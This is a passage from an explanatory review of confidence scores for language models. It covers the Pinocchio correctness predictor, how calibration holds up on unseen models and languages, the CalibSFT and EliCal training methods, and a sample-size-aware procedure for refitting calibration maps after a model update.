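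### What Pinocchio reads

A score like this could do well just by recognising hard questions. To test this, Hayes and colleagues looked at 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't. On comparisons between responses to the same question, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726. That is well above chance but well below the main result of 0.863, so difficulty probably accounts for part of that result.

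The researchers also tested whether Pinocchio's scores depend mainly on hedges. Deleting words such as "maybe" and "I think" from every response changed the AUROC by less than 0.002. Inserting them lowered it by 0.019 according to the main text, or by 0.006 according to the appendix. Either way, hedges barely affect the ranking. But the inserted hedges lowered the predicted probability by 5.6 points on average, so Pinocchio could be miscalibrated on a model that hedges more.

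Pinocchio's prompt normally includes the names of the benchmark and the model. Without them, the AUROC falls to 0.813. The lower figure is probably closer to what a user would see, since users' questions don't come from a named benchmark.

Sampling methods did much worse than Pinocchio. The researchers drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on 700 hard questions. The best sampling method had an AUROC of 0.574, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio, and two measures of agreement in meaning had AUROCs of 0.476 and 0.477. Drawing 40 answers per question didn't help. The same code reached 0.740 on easier trivia questions, so the failure isn't a programming error. On hard questions, the model often repeated the same mistake in every sample.

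However, pooling the questions exaggerates Pinocchio's lead. The 700 questions come from seven benchmarks, on which Llama's accuracy ranged from 2% to 53%, so a score can reach a much higher pooled AUROC just by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones. Computing the AUROC within each benchmark and averaging the seven results gives about 0.75 for Pinocchio and 0.63 for the best sampling method, which is half the pooled gap. The two measures of agreement stay near chance.

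Pinocchio's main limitation for explanations is that it predicts whether a response is correct, not whether its explanation is faithful. It doesn't identify valid reasoning steps either. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual steps, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. A similar model could in principle predict faithfulness, but it would need thousands of faithfulness labels.

### Using the score on unseen models

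Hayes and colleagues then applied Pinocchio, without retraining, to thirteen models that had supplied none of its training data. The mean AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.862 for the original seven models. The lowest was 0.783, for Claude Opus 4.6. The AUROC was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained.

Performance on unseen models depended on which models were used for training. A version trained on only the four strongest models reached 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding the three weaker ones raised that to 0.814. Adding models also added data, so the greater variety of models may not fully explain the improvement.

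Reusing the score on another model worsened calibration more. For four of the unseen models, the researchers fitted recalibration maps to 100 labelled responses and tested them on the rest.

| Model | AUROC | ECE before refitting | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
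| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Ranking therefore carried over much better than calibration, and recalibrating with 100 labels corrected most of the loss in calibration. Isotonic regression did slightly better than Platt scaling here, despite the small sample. When the researchers left whole subject areas out of the training, Platt scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.050 against 0.080 for isotonic regression. Ranking also got worse on the left-out subjects, and refitting couldn't restore it.

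One plausible reason for the pattern is that the new models are less accurate. Suppose Pinocchio gives right answers the same range of scores whichever model wrote them, and likewise for wrong answers. A change in accuracy then shifts every log-odds by the same amount:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

If accuracy drops from 50% to 20%, a response with a score of 0.70 has a 37% chance of being right. The responses stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but every score is too high. Platt scaling can correct this by changing b alone.

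A predictor can stay calibrated on models it wasn't trained on. Xiao and colleagues trained one on the answers that eight models of very different sizes gave to questions from MMLU, an academic question set. On two unseen models answering the same kind of question, the predictor's ECE was only 0.017 and 0.029. On trivia questions, its AUROC was as good as that of a predictor trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE rose to 0.105. Refitting on 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to 0.031.

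Ranking can also fail while calibration holds. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a simple predictor on a model's internal activity while it answered questions in French, then used it in five other languages. With Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, moving to Japanese lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.64 but raised the ECE only from 0.12 to 0.16. On another set, moving to Russian lowered the AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.72 but raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.42.

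Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse the more two languages differ, while calibration depends more on whether the model is about equally accurate in both. The Russian case shows that similar accuracy isn't enough, since the model was right 27% of the time in French and 22% in Russian.

A recalibration map sometimes works on new data without refitting. Yeh and colleagues fitted hedge corrections on one question set, and these also reduced average ECE on two others. But this isn't guaranteed, so each new use requires separate tests of ranking and calibration.

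### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers who can retrain a model can try to improve the stated confidence itself, for example by rewarding the model for accurate confidence as well as right answers. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that rewards only teach a model about confidences it states. The three models in the paper stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so they had little chance to learn when a low number was right.

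The paper's solution, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before the rewards. For each mathematics problem, the model writes 50 answers. If q is the share of right answers and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence that the model should learn to state is

target = 0.5q + 0.5z

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The average target is 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy on the problem. The training set includes the same number of examples for each target value, so the model is also trained on low confidences. It learns confidence from all the answers but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the right ones.

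The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained only on mathematics. Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks. The subjects other than mathematics are mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. "Rewards" refers to RLCR, one of five reward methods in the study.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
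| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Rewards only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then rewards | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone made the model less overconfident and nearly halved the ECE, but it also made the model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Adding rewards improved both the ECE and the ranking, but the ECE was still twice as high as in mathematics. A user who relied on the mathematics result would therefore trust the model too much elsewhere.

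The researchers also trained the model to state "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage. Even after both stages of training, AUROC was lower with labels than with percentages (0.80 versus 0.86 for mathematics, and 0.68 versus 0.71 for other subjects), because three labels can't express small differences in confidence.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes EliCal, a two-stage method meant to reduce the number of correctness labels needed. A model first learns to predict how often its own sampled answers will agree, using more than 560,000 questions and no correctness labels. It then learns from 1,000 questions for which the researchers measured its accuracy. After training, the model gives its confidence before it answers, without repeated sampling.

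The researchers tested this on five sets of factual questions left out of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC was 0.70 after the first stage and 0.84 after both. Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone gave 0.77, and training on correctness labels for all 560,000 gave 0.86.

Most of the unseen questions came from Wikipedia, like the training questions, so they were a fairly easy test of transfer. Ni and colleagues also used MMLU, whose multiple-choice format is quite different. EliCal ranked answers on MMLU better than training on correctness labels alone did, even when that training used every label.

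This saves less work than it seems to for anyone who wants to predict faithfulness. Another model graded 20 sampled answers to each of the 1,000 questions against a key, but labeling faithfulness would require an experiment on the model for each explanation. CalibSFT and EliCal also require access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

### After a model update

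When a provider replaces a model, the old map may no longer fit, even if accuracy has improved. Hayes and colleagues advise checking a labelled sample from the intended use, refitting if only the probabilities have shifted, and retraining the predictor if the ranking has got worse. The following procedure extends that advice to explanations and to users who can't retrain anything:

1. Freeze the elicitation protocol. Keep the prompt, scale, sampling settings and grading rule unchanged, and record the exact version of the new model.
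2. Draw a fresh sample of cases from current use, run the new model on them and label the outcomes with the confidences hidden. An old answer key still works, but faithfulness labels have to come from new tests on the new model.
3. Calculate the AUROC and its 95% interval.
4. Apply the old map and compare the average probability with the share of true cases. Then compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction.
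5. If the ranking holds but the probabilities are wrong, refit the map on part of the sample and test it on the rest. Any conformal threshold needs refitting too.
6. If the ranking has failed, stop using the score to accept individual cases. Abstain or send them to a person until a different score passes the test.

The size of the sample limits what these checks can show. If a model has a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy over n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 80 right answers out of 100, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%. Halving the interval's width takes about 400 cases, and narrowing it to three points on either side takes nearly 700.

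A hundred cases give a much less precise estimate of accuracy at any single level of confidence. If they fall evenly into five bins and 16 of the 20 in one bin are right, the interval for that bin is 58% to 92%. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance in such a sample, so an ECE of that size is no reason to reject the old map. The overall gap between average probability and accuracy is a more sensitive test. If a new map is needed, one with one or two constants is safer to fit than one with a separate value for each bin.

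Suppose the old map is the Platt curve from the first example, with a = 0.83 and b = −0.67. On 100 fresh cases from the new model, it predicts an average of 72%, but only 55 answers are right. The standard error is about five points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The AUROC is 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the score still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. With so few labels, one can keep a and change only b. Lowering b by logit(0.72) − logit(0.55), or about 0.74, roughly closes the gap, and a stated confidence of 90% then maps to 60% instead of 76%. The new map should be checked on a second labelled sample before anyone relies on it.

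If the AUROC were 0.52 instead, its interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.63. The ranking might be slightly useful, slightly harmful or worthless, and more labels could show which. Until then, the data only support assigning every answer the same probability, 55%, so all of them should be reviewed.
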